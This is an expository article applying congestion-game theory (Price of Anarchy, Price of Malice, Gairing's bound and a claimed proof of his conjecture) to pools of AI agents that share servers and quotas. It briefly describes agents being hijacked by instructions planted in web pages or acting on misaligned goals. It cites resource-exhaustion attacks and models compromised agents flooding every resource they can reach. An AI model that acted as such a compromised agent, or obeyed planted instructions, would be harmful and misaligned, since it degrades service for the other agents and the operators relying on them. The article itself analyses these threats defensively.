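# The Price of Malice in pools of AI agents that share resources

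## AI agents that share resources, and the games that model them

The Price of Malice is a measure from game theory that compares a shared system in which every user acts in its own interest with one in which some users try to harm the rest. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) introduced it in *When Selfish Meets Evil* for networked computers whose owners must decide whether to install anti-virus software. Other theorists soon applied it to congestion games, the standard model of roads, networks and servers that slow down as more users use them. Groups of AI agents now share servers, tools and quotas in much the same way, and an attacker can take over some of those agents. It is an open question whether the classical results put a limit on the resulting harm to the other agents.

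### A pool of one hundred agents

Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents. Each is a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls a model server at every step. The company has ten identical servers. An agent may send its work to any of them, and the more agents a server handles, the longer each agent waits. An agent pool is any set of agents that share compute, tools or an API quota (a provider's cap on requests in a given period).

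Each agent in this pool has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. A compromised agent no longer serves the pool, either because an attacker has hijacked it, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it reads, or because its own goals are misaligned. The remaining agents are clean, and each tries to finish its own task at the least cost to itself. Whether an agent is clean or compromised is its type, which the other agents cannot see. The expected number of compromised agents, written Δ, is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If agents are compromised independently of one another, the chance that the pool contains none is about 0.6 percent, so the company should plan for some.

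An attacker could realistically aim to slow the other agents down. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) lists resource exhaustion among the goals of attacks on systems of several language-model agents, and gives the example of messages between agents that keep growing until they overload whatever processes them. Attackers also have other goals, such as stealing data, and limiting delay does not protect against those.

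In game theory terms, the agents are the players, the servers are the resources, and the wait on a server is its delay. The social cost is the average delay of the clean agents. It excludes compromised agents because, as Moscibroda and his co-authors noted in 2006, a malicious player could otherwise drive up the social cost just by raising its own costs, and there is no particular reason to keep those low.

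### Congestion games and Nash equilibrium

*The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, defines a congestion game by a set of players, a set of resources, the bundles of resources available to each player, and a delay function for each resource. Each player chooses one bundle, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources in that bundle. The delay function gives a resource's delay for each number of users, regardless of who they are.

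In the running example, every bundle holds a single server. An agent that needs a model, a search tool and a database would choose among bundles of three, and that difference matters a good deal.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower its own cost by changing its choice while all other players keep theirs. Formally, if A is the list of all choices and c<sub>i</sub>(A) is the cost to player i, then c<sub>i</sub>(A) must be no larger than player i's cost after any switch i could make alone. The equilibrium is pure if every player picks one bundle, and mixed if some players choose at random.

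If the delay on each of the ten servers equals the number of agents on it, ten agents on every server is an equilibrium, since an agent that moved would become the eleventh on another server. With eleven on one server and nine on another, an agent on the crowded server would gain by moving. So every pure equilibrium spreads the agents evenly, with an average delay of 10, and no central planner could do better. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent picks a server at random. Each agent then expects to share its server with 99/10 others, so its expected delay is 10.9, which is 9 percent worse than under the even split.

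Robert Rosenthal, who introduced congestion games in 1973, showed that they always have a pure equilibrium. His argument uses a number called the potential, which is the sum, over all resources, of the delays each resource would have with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current load. When a player switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own total delay. Every self-interested move therefore lowers the potential, and since there are only finitely many arrangements, the moves must end at a pure equilibrium.

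### The Price of Anarchy and a game with three players

A stable equilibrium can still have a higher social cost than necessary. The Price of Anarchy (PoA) is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable social cost, when no players are malicious. It is 1 for the pure equilibria of the ten-server pool, but it can be much higher when agents choose bundles, as a small game devised by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias shows. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, Gairing (2008) later used this game as a starting point for studying hidden malice.

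Picture three agents in a circle, each with a server and a database of its own, six resources in all. Agent 1 can do its task with its own server and its own database. Or it can use the server of agent 2 together with the databases of agents 2 and 3. Agents 2 and 3 have the same two options, shifted round the circle. The delay on every resource equals its number of users. (Gairing's version adds the option of using all six resources at once, which is useless to a clean agent and ideal for a malicious one.) Agent 1 then faces these delays:

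| Agent 1 uses | The other two use their own resources | The other two use their neighbours' resources |
|---|---|---|
| its own server and database | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| its neighbours' server and databases | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |

If all three agents use their own resources, each has a cost of 2. This is the optimum and also an equilibrium, because switching alone would raise an agent's cost to 6. If all three use their neighbours' resources instead, each has a cost of 5. An agent that switches back to its own pair alone still has a cost of 5, because the others are using those resources. This state is therefore also an equilibrium, and the Price of Anarchy is 5/2.

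Nothing in this class of games is worse. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that 5/2 is the ceiling for pure equilibria in every congestion game with affine delay functions, those whose graphs are straight lines, provided that neither the slope nor the starting value is negative. The proof is short, and the bounds with malicious players grow out of it. It is enough to take delay equal to load. Say that a resource has x users at the equilibrium and y users at the optimum. A player who switched alone to its optimal bundle would find at most x + 1 users, itself included, on each resource there. By the definition of equilibrium, no player gains from that switch. Adding up over all players, the total cost at equilibrium is at most the sum of y(x + 1) over all resources. For whole numbers,

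y(x + 1) ≤ x²/3 + 5y²/3.

The sum of x² is the total delay at equilibrium, since each of x users faces a delay of x, and the sum of y² is the total delay at the optimum. The total delay at equilibrium is therefore at most one third of itself plus five thirds of the total delay at the optimum, which means it is at most 5/2 times the optimum. For a resource that anyone uses, the two sides of the inequality are equal only if the resource has one user at the optimum and one or two at equilibrium. These are the loads in the three-player game, where each server has one user at equilibrium and each database has two.

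How much weight an operator should give such a worst case depends partly on how stable it is. The bad equilibrium rests on a tie, 5 against 5, which a small change can break. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) addresses this weakness with a method for computing an upper limit on the Price of Anarchy from the agents' "stability margin", roughly how much they prefer their equilibrium choices. In the three-player game, the agents do not prefer their equilibrium choice to their optimal one, so even a small probability of malice can move them back to the optimal choice. This is an instance of the "windfall of malice".

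The 5/2 guarantee requires that the delay functions not have a negative starting value. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that with a negative starting value the Price of Anarchy is unbounded, even if there are only two agents and every delay that can occur is positive and rises with load. To illustrate the effect in the three-player game, let the delay be the load minus 0.9, so that a lone user waits 0.1, two users wait 1.1 each and three wait 2.1 each. Each agent now waits a total of 0.2 in the optimum and 0.1 + 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.3 in the bad state. An agent that switched back alone would wait 3.2, so the bad state is still an equilibrium, now without relying on a tie, and it is 11.5 times worse than the optimum. A service can have this kind of delay if it answers almost at once when idle but slows sharply as soon as two agents share it. An engineer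 who fits a straight line to measured delays can easily get a negative starting value without noticing that the 5/2 guarantee no longer applies.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved a slightly weaker upper bound of about 2.618 on the Price of Anarchy for mixed equilibria. In non-atomic games, where the load is a continuous flow and each player controls a negligible part of it, Roughgarden and Tardos had already shown that the Price of Anarchy with affine delay is at most 4/3. All of these figures concern average delay. If the social cost is instead the delay of the worst-off player, the Price of Anarchy can grow with the square root of the number of players, so one agent may wait very long even when the average delay is acceptable.

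### Three measures of malice

With malicious players in the system, theorists have asked three different questions and given two of the answers the same name.

Moscibroda and his co-authors compared worst cases. They first defined the Price of Byzantine Anarchy (PoB), after the computer scientists' word for components that may behave in any way, however hostile. It is the social cost of the worst equilibrium with b malicious players, divided by the best achievable social cost without them. Their Price of Malice (PoM) is then

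PoM(b) = PoB(b) / PoB(0),

where PoB(0) is the ordinary Price of Anarchy. In their anti-virus game, protection costs 1, an infection costs L, and the malicious computers only pretend to have protection. If the s selfish players know nothing of this and b is less than about half of L, the Price of Malice grows in proportion to 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL). Doubling the number of malicious computers can thus do far more than double the harm.

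Gairing adapted the ratio to congestion games in which types are hidden. Each player is malicious with some probability, the others know only that probability, and Δ replaces b. A malicious player tries to maximize the average delay of the clean players. The worst case is taken over Bayesian Nash equilibria, which are states where no player of either type can do better by changing only its own choice, given the probabilities of the others' types. This is the version that fits the pool of 100 agents, and from here on "Price of Malice" means this ratio unless noted otherwise.

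Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, objected to the 2006 ratio because it divides one worst case by another, and the two may come from different games. Two invented pools illustrate the problem, with average delays given in seconds.

| | Best achievable | Equilibrium, all agents clean | Equilibrium, some agents compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
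| Pool A | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Pool B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the two pools together form the class of games under study, the worst ratio is 5/2 = 2.5 without malice and 5.2/2 = 2.6 with malice, both from pool A. The Price of Malice of the class is therefore 2.6/2.5 = 1.04. This low figure does not reflect the harm in pool B, where the compromised agents have doubled everyone's delay.

Pool A alone also has a Price of Malice of 1.04, and because this comparison is within one game, the objection does not apply. The number is still misleading. Malice adds only 4 percent because the clean agents' own choices already make them wait 2.6 times as long as they need to. Pool B has a Price of Malice of 2, yet it serves its clean agents faster. A Price of Malice near 1 therefore does not show that a pool is working well. An operator who wants to know how long clean agents will wait should look at the Price of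 Byzantine Anarchy, which is the product of the other two prices.

It can still be useful to separate the two factors. Moscibroda's group called them orthogonal, since either can be large while the other is small, and they also have different remedies. Charges or payments can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Malicious players do not respond to incentives, so often the only remedy is to exclude them or at least limit their number.

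Babaioff and his co-authors put a rate in place of the ratio. They work with continuous flow and let one malicious player control a share ε of the traffic in a given game. If D(ε) is the delay per unit of clean traffic at the worst equilibrium, their price of malice is the limit of

(D(ε) − D(0)) / (ε D(0))

as ε shrinks to zero. A rate of 3 means that when 1 percent of the traffic turns malicious, the clean traffic slows down by about 3 percent. The comparison stays within a single game, so no mismatch of the kind in the table can arise. It does require that an equilibrium exist once the malicious player has joined, and Rosenthal's argument no longer guarantees a pure one. Babaioff and colleagues proved that there is always an equilibrium if the malicious player may choose its routes at random, a result on which *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) builds in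 its study of how hard such equilibria are to compute.

The rate is defined as a limit, so it describes the effect of malicious agents only as their share of the pool approaches zero. At a share of 5 percent, a rate of 3 suggests a 15 percent slowdown, but only if the slowdown grows in a straight line, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The paper also didn't establish a general upper bound on the rate. It showed that the rate can be large even in networks without loops, and left open whether the number of links and the relative slope of the delays (the largest percentage rise in delay caused by a 1 percent rise in load) are enough to bound it.

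For the ten-server pool, treated as continuous flow with delay equal to load, the rate is zero. If compromised traffic concentrates on one server, clean traffic moves to the others until all ten carry the same load again, and the delay is still 10. A compromised agent that can only occupy one place on one server therefore has the same effect on delay as a clean agent. To cause harm, it must do something a clean agent would not, such as load many servers at once.

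*The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) studies a model without selfish agents. A single planner directs all the clean traffic to minimise its total delay, while an opponent directs a share α of the traffic to maximise that delay. The paper defines the Cost of Malice as the clean traffic's resulting total delay divided by its proportional share of the optimum, which is (1 − α) times the lowest total delay achievable for all traffic. It chose this name to avoid a third "price of malice". For parallel servers with affine delay, the Cost of Malice is at most 1 + α/2. With α at 5 percent, a planner in charge of the clean agents could therefore keep their average delay within 2.5 percent of the optimum, whatever the compromised traffic did. The paper also proves that in this setting the opponent can do no more damage than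 an equal amount of selfish traffic, which agrees with the zero rate just found. Neither result holds in general networks. If one route is added that runs through every link, the opponent can flood them all, producing a Cost of Malice proportional to the number of links.

The company with 100 agents runs one particular pool, so the rate is the closest match to its question, if it knows its delay functions well enough to compute one. The Cost of Malice applies only if a central scheduler places the clean agents. The ratio is the crudest of the measures, but it has proven bounds that require no knowledge of which agents are compromised or of the pool's details. That is a strong reason to use it for someone who wants a guarantee in advance, as long as they also consider the Price of Anarchy.

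### What exists for AI agents

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to prove a bound on any of these measures for AI agents. There is separate work on AI agents that share resources and on the games that model them.

The most closely related work, from Google DeepMind, is *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026). It studies a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Here the Price of Anarchy is a fraction of the best achievable value, so higher is better. The classical guarantee for such auctions is 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent. The paper shows that it rises to about 82 percent if at least two bidders always value the prompt at half the expected top value or more, which is plausible where many models have similar abilities. The analysis assumes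 that every bidder seeks its own profit and that none bids more than the prompt is worth to it, because overbidding risks a loss. A hijacked agent that spends its owner's money has no reason to avoid overbidding, so the guarantee cannot simply be extended to a market with compromised bidders.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Bergemann, 2026) models a setting closer to the pool of servers. Its players are users of a shared language-model service, who adapt the model either by retraining it on their own data, which takes a lot of computation, or by putting examples in the prompt, which takes little. Each user's choice slows the service for the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that the level of congestion at equilibrium is unique, and find that making retraining more expensive may at first increase congestion, before users shift to the lighter method. This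 is a congestion game about AI services, but its players are all self-interested and none are malicious.

Some experiments use language models as the players. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents compete for capacity on a network, and caution that the results depend on the prompt, the context and the model. Johnson (2026) studies populations of AI agents that compete for scarce resources like charging slots or relay bandwidth, and varies, among other things, the diversity of the underlying models and what each agent learns for itself. Both papers examine how agents behave when resources are short, but neither gives a Price of Malice.

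Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents. They trace each attack from its point of entry, through the exchanges between agents, to the failure of the system, and they list the design of comparable metrics among the field's open problems. They also argue that a claim that a system tolerates some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete without a definition of who counts as a member. This bears directly on Δ, because if agents can start further agents during a task, a pool that began with 100 members and a 5 percent risk for each may soon have a different size and a different risk per member.

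## The bound when nobody knows which agents are compromised

To compute Gairing's bound, the operator only needs to know the expected number of compromised agents, Δ, not which agents they are or what they want. For the pool of 100 agents, where Δ is 5, the bound is 9. This means that with affine delay, in any equilibrium, the clean agents wait on average at most nine times as long as they would under the best arrangement of a fully clean pool. The proof takes about a page, and each step depends on a property that a real pool may not have.

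### A game in which every player has two plans

Gairing models hidden malice with a method that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1967 for games whose players lack information about one another. Each player has a clean version and a malicious version, and chance decides which one acts. Player u is malicious with probability p<sub>u</sub>, independently of the other players. All players know these probabilities, and Δ is their sum.

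A strategy is therefore a pair of bundles, one for when the agent is clean and one for when it is compromised. Agent 17 might plan to use server 3 in the first case and server 8 in the second. Both bundles come from the same list, so in this model hijacking an agent gives it no new access.

A clean agent cannot know how crowded a server will be, but it can calculate an expected load. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, every other agent adds 0.95 to the expected load if it would choose the server when clean, and 0.05 if it would choose it when compromised. If nine others would use server 3 when clean and twenty would use it when compromised, a clean agent on server 3 expects a load of 1 + 9 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.05 = 10.55, counting itself. A clean agent's cost is the sum of the delays its resources would have at their expected loads.

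d<sub>u</sub> is the expected delay of player u if it is clean. The social cost is the average of these delays, each weighted by 1 − p<sub>u</sub>, so a player that is probably malicious gets little weight.

### The upper bound, step by step

Let every agent have the same probability p of being compromised, and let the delay on each resource equal its load. The argument for delays with other slopes and non-negative starting values is the same except for extra notation. This game may have no pure equilibrium, but the argument also covers random choices, since we can average each line over them. For a given resource, let x be the expected number of clean agents on it at equilibrium, and let y be the number of agents that use it at the optimum.

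Suppose a clean agent considers switching, alone, to the bundle it would have at the optimum. On each resource in that bundle, the expected clean load is at most x. The expected malicious load is at most Δ, because Δ is the expected number of compromised agents, even if all of them load that resource. Counting the agent itself, the expected load is at most x + Δ + 1. At equilibrium, switching cannot make the agent better off, so d<sub>u</sub> is at most the sum of x + Δ + 1 over the resources in its optimal bundle.

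Now multiply by 1 − p and add over all agents. A resource with y users at the optimum appears y times in the sum. If C stands for the total of (1 − p)d<sub>u</sub>, then

C ≤ (1 − p) × sum of y(x + Δ + 1).

The right-hand side mixes the equilibrium load x with the optimal load y, and the next step pulls them apart. Since y is a whole number, y(Δ + 1) is at most y²(Δ + 1). For the product xy, Gairing uses the inequality

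xy ≤ cx² + y²/(4c),

which holds for every positive c because the right side exceeds the left by (y/2 − cx)²/c, and a square is never negative. Together these give

C ≤ (1 − p)(Δ + 1 + 1/(4c)) × sum of y² + c × sum of x².

Both sums have a meaning. The sum of y² is the total delay at the optimum. The sum of x² is at most C, because clean agents on a resource with expected clean load x wait at least x there. Moving that term to the left and dividing by the expected number of clean agents, n(1 − p), leaves

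PoB(Δ) ≤ (Δ + 1 + 1/(4c)) / (1 − c).

The constant c is still free. The right side is smallest at c = (√(5 + 4Δ) − 1)/(4(Δ + 1)), and the bound becomes

PoB(Δ) ≤ Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2.

With Δ = 5 the square root is 5, the best c is 1/6, and the bound is 5 + 4 = 9.

If the probabilities differ, Gairing proves the same bound multiplied by (1 − p<sub>min</sub>) × n/(n − Δ), where p<sub>min</sub> is the smallest of them. Suppose 50 of the 100 agents read web pages and each has a 10 percent risk of being compromised, while the other 50 never read them and have no risk. Δ is still 5 and p<sub>min</sub> is 0, so the extra factor is 100/95 and the bound rises from 9 to about 9.5.

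The same formula covers a pool in which everyone knows who is compromised. Setting p<sub>u</sub> to 1 for five agents and to 0 for the other 95 again gives about 9.5, so the published guarantee is no weaker when the compromised agents are hidden than when they are known. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) gives a similar result for routing games in which all players are self-interested but each has a private origin and destination, much as an agent might have a private task that determines which tools it needs. If these origin-destination pairs are independent across players, the Price of Anarchy with affine delay is still at most 5/2, for mixed equilibria as well as pure ones.

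In Roughgarden's setting, an agent that does not know the others' tasks cannot know its own part in the optimum, so it has no fixed bundle to compare with. His proof therefore has the agent draw imaginary tasks for the others from the known probabilities and consider the bundle it would have in the optimum for those tasks. Gairing's proof can make the comparison directly, because its optimum is that of the fully clean pool and does not depend on anyone's type. In both cases, ignorance by itself does not weaken the guarantee. The bound rises from about 2.6 to 9 because of the load that five compromised agents can add.

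### Games that come close to the bound

A very simple pool reaches about two thirds of the bound of 9. Each of 100 agents has its own server and can use either that server or all 100 at once. Without malice, each agent uses only its own server and has a delay of 1. A compromised agent uses all 100. Each clean agent then expects 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 extra units of load on its server, so its expected delay is 5.95. As such a pool grows, the factor approaches Δ + 1.

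To get beyond Δ + 1, the clean agents must also make poor choices of their own. Gairing achieves this with the circle game of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, who had already used it with any number of agents from three up. As in the three-player case, an agent may use its own server and database, or the next agent's server together with the databases of the next two. Gairing adds the option of using every resource in the game, and an adjustable slope for the servers. The delay on a database equals its load. The delay on a server is its load times the slope s, and Gairing sets

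s = (1 + (n − 1)p) / (1 − p).

With 100 agents and p = 0.05, s is about 6.26. At the optimum, every agent uses its own pair and has a delay of 1 + s, about 7.26. In the bad equilibrium, every compromised agent loads every resource and every clean agent uses its neighbours' resources. A clean agent shares its server only with compromised agents. The expected load there, including its own, is 5.95, which gives a delay of 5.95 × 6.26, or about 37.3. Each of its two databases also carries another clean agent, which raises the expected load to 6.9, so the two databases add 13.8. The total delay is about 51.1, which is 7.03 times the optimum.

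An agent that switched back to its own pair would find a load of 6.9 on the server and 7.85 on the database, so its delay would still be about 51.1. The slope has such an odd value because it has to make the two options equally bad. As the pool grows and p shrinks with Δ held fixed, the ratio eventually exceeds any value below Δ + 2.

This worst case depends much less on the tie than the worst case without malice does. For games without malicious players, *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* proves that in any game that attains the worst possible Price of Anarchy, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its optimal one. With malice and Δ = 5 in a very large circle, a slope of 6 produces the tie. If the slope is doubled to 12, a clean agent has a delay of 86 at the bad equilibrium and would have 92 if it switched back, so it has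 a definite reason to stay. The optimum is 13, and the ratio is still 6.6. Without malice, doubling the slope from 1 to 2 lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 2. The pool with one server per agent has no tie, and its ratio is close to 6. An operator can reasonably hope that small differences between agents will break up a bad equilibrium of the ordinary kind, but they will not remove the Δ + 1 that comes from flooding.

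Since PoB(Δ) is at least Δ + 2 and at most Δ plus a term that grows like √Δ, and the Price of Anarchy is the constant 5/2, Gairing concludes that the Price of Malice grows in proportion to Δ. In the running example, PoB is between 7 and 9, so the Price of Malice is between 7/2.5 = 2.8 and 9/2.5 = 3.6.

Malice can slow a single pool by a factor of more than 3.6; in the pool with one server per agent, the factor is 5.95. The Price of Malice is lower because, as Babaioff and his co-authors objected, it divides by a worst case from a different game. Malice slows any single pool by at most the Price of Byzantine Anarchy, since no equilibrium without malice can be better than the optimum.

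### Gairing's conjecture

The gap between the published bounds widens as Δ grows. At Δ = 100, the lower bound is 102 and the upper bound is about 111.6. Gairing conjectured in 2008 that PoB(Δ) is Δ plus a constant when all agents have the same probability of being malicious, which would make the square root in the upper bound an artefact of the proof. No later paper appears to have settled the question. The conjecture is true, and the proof is short. The proof below includes every step because it does not come from a published source.

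Gairing's argument is loose where it compares the sum of x² with the clean agents' delay. It includes the malicious load an agent would meet after switching but omits the malicious load the agent already bears. Keeping the malicious load on both sides closes the gap.

Let N be the number of agents that use a given resource when clean, which is a whole number, and let L be the total expected load on the resource, clean and malicious together. L is at most N + Δ. Every clean agent on the resource waits at least L there, and an agent that switched to it would wait at most L + 1. Write T for the sum of d<sub>u</sub> over all agents. Then T is at least the sum of NL and, by the definition of equilibrium, at most the sum of y(L + 1). Multiply the second fact by Δ + 3 and subtract the first:

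(Δ + 2)T ≤ sum of [(Δ + 3)y(L + 1) − NL].

The remaining step is to show that the bracket is at most ((Δ + 2)² + 1)y². The bracket equals (Δ + 3)y + L((Δ + 3)y − N).

If N is at least (Δ + 3)y, the second part is zero or negative, and the first part alone is within the limit.

If N is less than (Δ + 3)y, the bracket grows with L, so the worst case is L = N + Δ. For y = 1, the limit then exceeds the bracket by (N − 1)(N − 2), which is never negative for a whole number N. For y ≥ 2, the difference is a quadratic in N with a negative discriminant and a positive leading coefficient, so it is always positive.

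The sum of y² is n times the optimal social cost, and with equal probabilities T is n times the social cost at equilibrium. Hence

PoB(Δ) ≤ Δ + 2 + 1/(Δ + 2).

A non-negative starting value in the delay functions only adds slack to the inequality. When agents choose at random, the inequality holds in every outcome and therefore on average. As the number of agents grows, the ratio in the circle game tends to 2 + (Δ + 1)²/(Δ + 2), which equals the upper bound, so the bound cannot be lowered. For equal probabilities and affine delay, the Price of Byzantine Anarchy is therefore exactly Δ + 2 + 1/(Δ + 2), which gives the familiar 5/2 when Δ = 0. Equality requires one user per resource at the optimum and one or two clean users at equilibrium, as in the game with three agents, plus the full malicious load.

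As it stands, this argument does not work for unequal probabilities, because the weights 1 − p<sub>u</sub> no longer cancel. The published formula is still the one to use in that case.

### From 100 agents to 10,000

The table gives the bounds for several pools in which every agent has the same risk.

| Pool | Δ | Gairing's lower bound on PoB | Gairing's upper bound on PoB | Exact PoB | Exact Price of Malice |
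|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, 1 percent risk | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 100 agents, 5 percent risk | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7.14 | 2.86 |
| 100 agents, 20 percent risk | 20 | 22 | 26.1 | 22.05 | 8.82 |
| 10,000 agents, 1 percent risk | 100 | 102 | 111.6 | 102.01 | 40.8 |

The larger pool in the last row has one compromised agent in a hundred, while the smaller pool in the second row has one in twenty. Yet the larger pool's worst case is about fourteen times as bad, and its Price of Malice is about 41, or about 45 by Gairing's upper bound, because the formula uses the number of compromised agents, not their share of the pool. To keep Δ at 5 with 10,000 agents, the company would have to reduce the risk per agent to 0.05 percent. A security team may therefore report a falling rate of compromise while the pool's guarantee is getting worse.

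How seriously to take this depends on what the pool looks like. In the worst-case games each resource serves one or two clean agents, however large the pool, and a hundred extra units of load on such a resource are a disaster. On a server that already handles a thousand agents, a hundred more make a difference of about 10 percent. The proof can take this into account with a change to one step. It replaced y with y², which is wasteful when y is large. If every resource in use at the optimum has at least k users there, y is at most y²/k, and the term Δ + 1 shrinks to A = (Δ + 1)/k. For delay proportional to load, the rest of Gairing's argument then gives

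PoB ≤ A + (1 + √(1 + 4A))/2.

With the company's 100 agents on ten identical servers, k is 10, A is 0.6 and the bound is about 2.02. For 10,000 agents with a 1 percent risk on the same ten servers, k is 1,000, A is about 0.1 and the bound is about 1.19. Both bounds hold even if every compromised agent can load all ten servers at once. In pools like these, A is roughly the compromised share times the number of servers, so the bound does depend on that share.

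The number of compromised agents is therefore the right quantity to monitor when each agent depends on resources that few others use and a compromised agent could put load on all of those resources. Examples include a private database, a dedicated sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) or a small quota of the agent's own. When everyone shares a few large servers, the general bound is far too pessimistic.

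These figures are averages over the possible draws of types. In the pool of 100, the chance that ten or more agents are compromised at once is about 3 percent. Clean agents may then wait longer than the bound, but this doesn't violate the theorem, which only bounds the average wait over all draws. An operator who has promised customers a maximum delay every day needs a stronger result.

### What the proof relies on

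Gairing's upper bound rests on the following conditions.

1. Delay is affine, with no negative slope or starting value. The inequalities for x and y depend on this. So does the model itself, which takes the delay at the expected load where an agent cares about the expected delay. The two agree for a straight line. If delay were the square of the load, a server with no load half the time and a load of 2 otherwise would have an average delay of 2, while the delay at its average load would be 1.
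2. Each agent adds one unit of load to each resource it uses. A compromised agent may use every resource in the pool, but it cannot use any of them twice as hard as a clean agent would. Without this condition the malicious load on a resource could exceed Δ.
3. Types are independent. Learning that it is itself clean then gives an agent no information about the others, and the expected malicious load it faces is still at most Δ. Roughgarden's 5/2 needs the same condition, and he gives an example with correlated types in which it fails.
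4. Clean agents are in equilibrium, which means that none of them could lower its expected delay by switching alone.

The bound also depends on the model's assumptions that the pool has a fixed list of members and that a compromised agent can hurt the others only by adding load. The delay functions don't include delays caused by an agent that crashes a server, holds a lock on a database or feeds its neighbours false results.

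Of the conditions on clean agents, the second can be broken with the least harm to the guarantee. Roughgarden shows that if agents with different, privately known loads share resources with affine delay, and none of them is malicious, the guarantee weakens only from 2.5 to about 2.618, which is also the value of Gairing's upper bound at Δ = 0. The condition matters much more for compromised agents, because one that can send ten times the normal load counts as ten in the formula.

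The proof of the upper bound assumes nothing about compromised agents except that their expected load on any resource is at most Δ. The game defines them as maximizing the clean agents' delay, but the bound holds whatever their goals are. They may be trying to steal data, mine cryptocurrency or follow a badly specified goal, or they may be incompetent or do nothing. They do not have to be in equilibrium, because the proof applies the equilibrium condition only to clean agents, once for each. The shorter argument for the exact value has the same property. Only the lower bound needs compromised agents to do as much damage as they can.

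The bound is useful for AI agents mainly because it depends on how many agents are compromised and holds whatever those agents do. An operator can often estimate how many might fail from red-team tests (staged attacks on its own system) or past incidents, but it can rarely predict what a hijacked or misaligned agent will try to do. The bound makes stricter assumptions about the clean agents, which must respond correctly to congestion they can only estimate and keep doing so until none of them has a reason to change its choice of resources.

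## How many resources, and how much load, a compromised agent can reach

Gairing's bound covers the case where every compromised agent loads every resource that the clean agents need. Many pools give an agent less access than that. An agent's reach is the number of resources it can load at the same time. In the pool of 100 agents and ten servers, the harm ranges from unnoticeable to a slowdown of almost half, depending on reach.

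### One server or all ten

This calculation uses the running example and does not come from a published source. As before, each agent has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, and the delay on a server equals its load. Without malice, ten agents use each server, so each has a delay of 10.

Suppose first that a compromised agent can load only one server at a time. It does the most damage where it meets the most clean agents. An agent that would use server 3 when clean has nine colleagues there and ten potential victims on every other server, so once compromised it moves. Let the agents of server 1 move to server 2 when compromised, those of server 2 to server 3, and so on, with those of server 10 moving to server 1. A clean agent then expects a load of

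1 + 9 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 10.05,

made up of itself, its nine colleagues if they are clean, and the ten agents that would come from the neighbouring server if compromised. This is an equilibrium, since a clean agent that switched would expect a delay of at least 10.95.

The increase is half a percent, and it occurs only because an agent's load can't be divided. A compromised agent removes one unit of load from nine agents and adds one unit to ten others. If all agents pick their servers at random, this effect disappears. Each agent then shares its server with an average of 9.9 others, whatever their types, so the expected delay is 10.9 with or without malice.

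Now let a compromised agent load all ten servers at once. Each of the 99 other agents might do so, and a clean agent expects

1 + 9 × 0.95 + 99 × 0.05 = 14.5.

The same five compromised agents now increase the clean agents' delay by 45 percent. Between the two extremes, each additional server that a compromised agent can reach adds about half a unit of delay, from 10.55 with two servers to 12.05 with five.

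The effect is larger where agents don't share. In the pool from the last section where each of 100 agents has its own server, the clean agents' expected delay rises from 1 to 1.05 if each compromised agent can reach one server, and to 5.95 if each can reach all of them.

Only simultaneous load counts towards reach. An agent that visits ten servers in turn and spends a tenth of its time on each adds an average load of a tenth of a unit to each, so it belongs in the first case. An agent with a key that works on all ten servers and permission to send requests in parallel has a reach of ten, even if it has never used more than one server. An operator has to work out reach from the agents' permissions, because their past behaviour usually understates it.

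### Servers side by side

The result for a reach of one extends beyond ten identical servers. Malice has little effect in load balancing games, in which each unit of traffic uses exactly one of several parallel servers. As the first section stated, if delay is affine and a planner directs the clean traffic, the Cost of Malice in these games is at most 1 + α/2, where α is the malicious share of traffic.

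In the proof by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the planner follows a simple rule. It takes the best division of the whole traffic among the servers and sends 1 − α of each server's portion there. If server i has delay a<sub>i</sub>x + b<sub>i</sub> at load x, the opponent does the most harm by sending everything to the server where a<sub>i</sub> times the clean load is greatest. Let OPT be the lowest total delay achievable for all traffic. At the optimum, an extra unit of traffic would add the same total delay on every server in use, and from this it follows that the clean traffic's total delay is at most

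(1 − α) × OPT × [(1 − α) + 3α/2] = (1 − α) × OPT × (1 + α/2).

The 3/2 is needed only because of the fixed delays b<sub>i</sub>. If they are all zero, it shrinks to 1 and malice does not hurt the planner. Even with fixed delays, the rule can be too pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, the first server always has a delay of 1, and the second has a delay that rises very steeply with load. The rule leaves some clean traffic on the second server, where the opponent can slow it down, and the cost comes close to 1 + α/2. A planner that moved all clean traffic to the first server would lose almost nothing.

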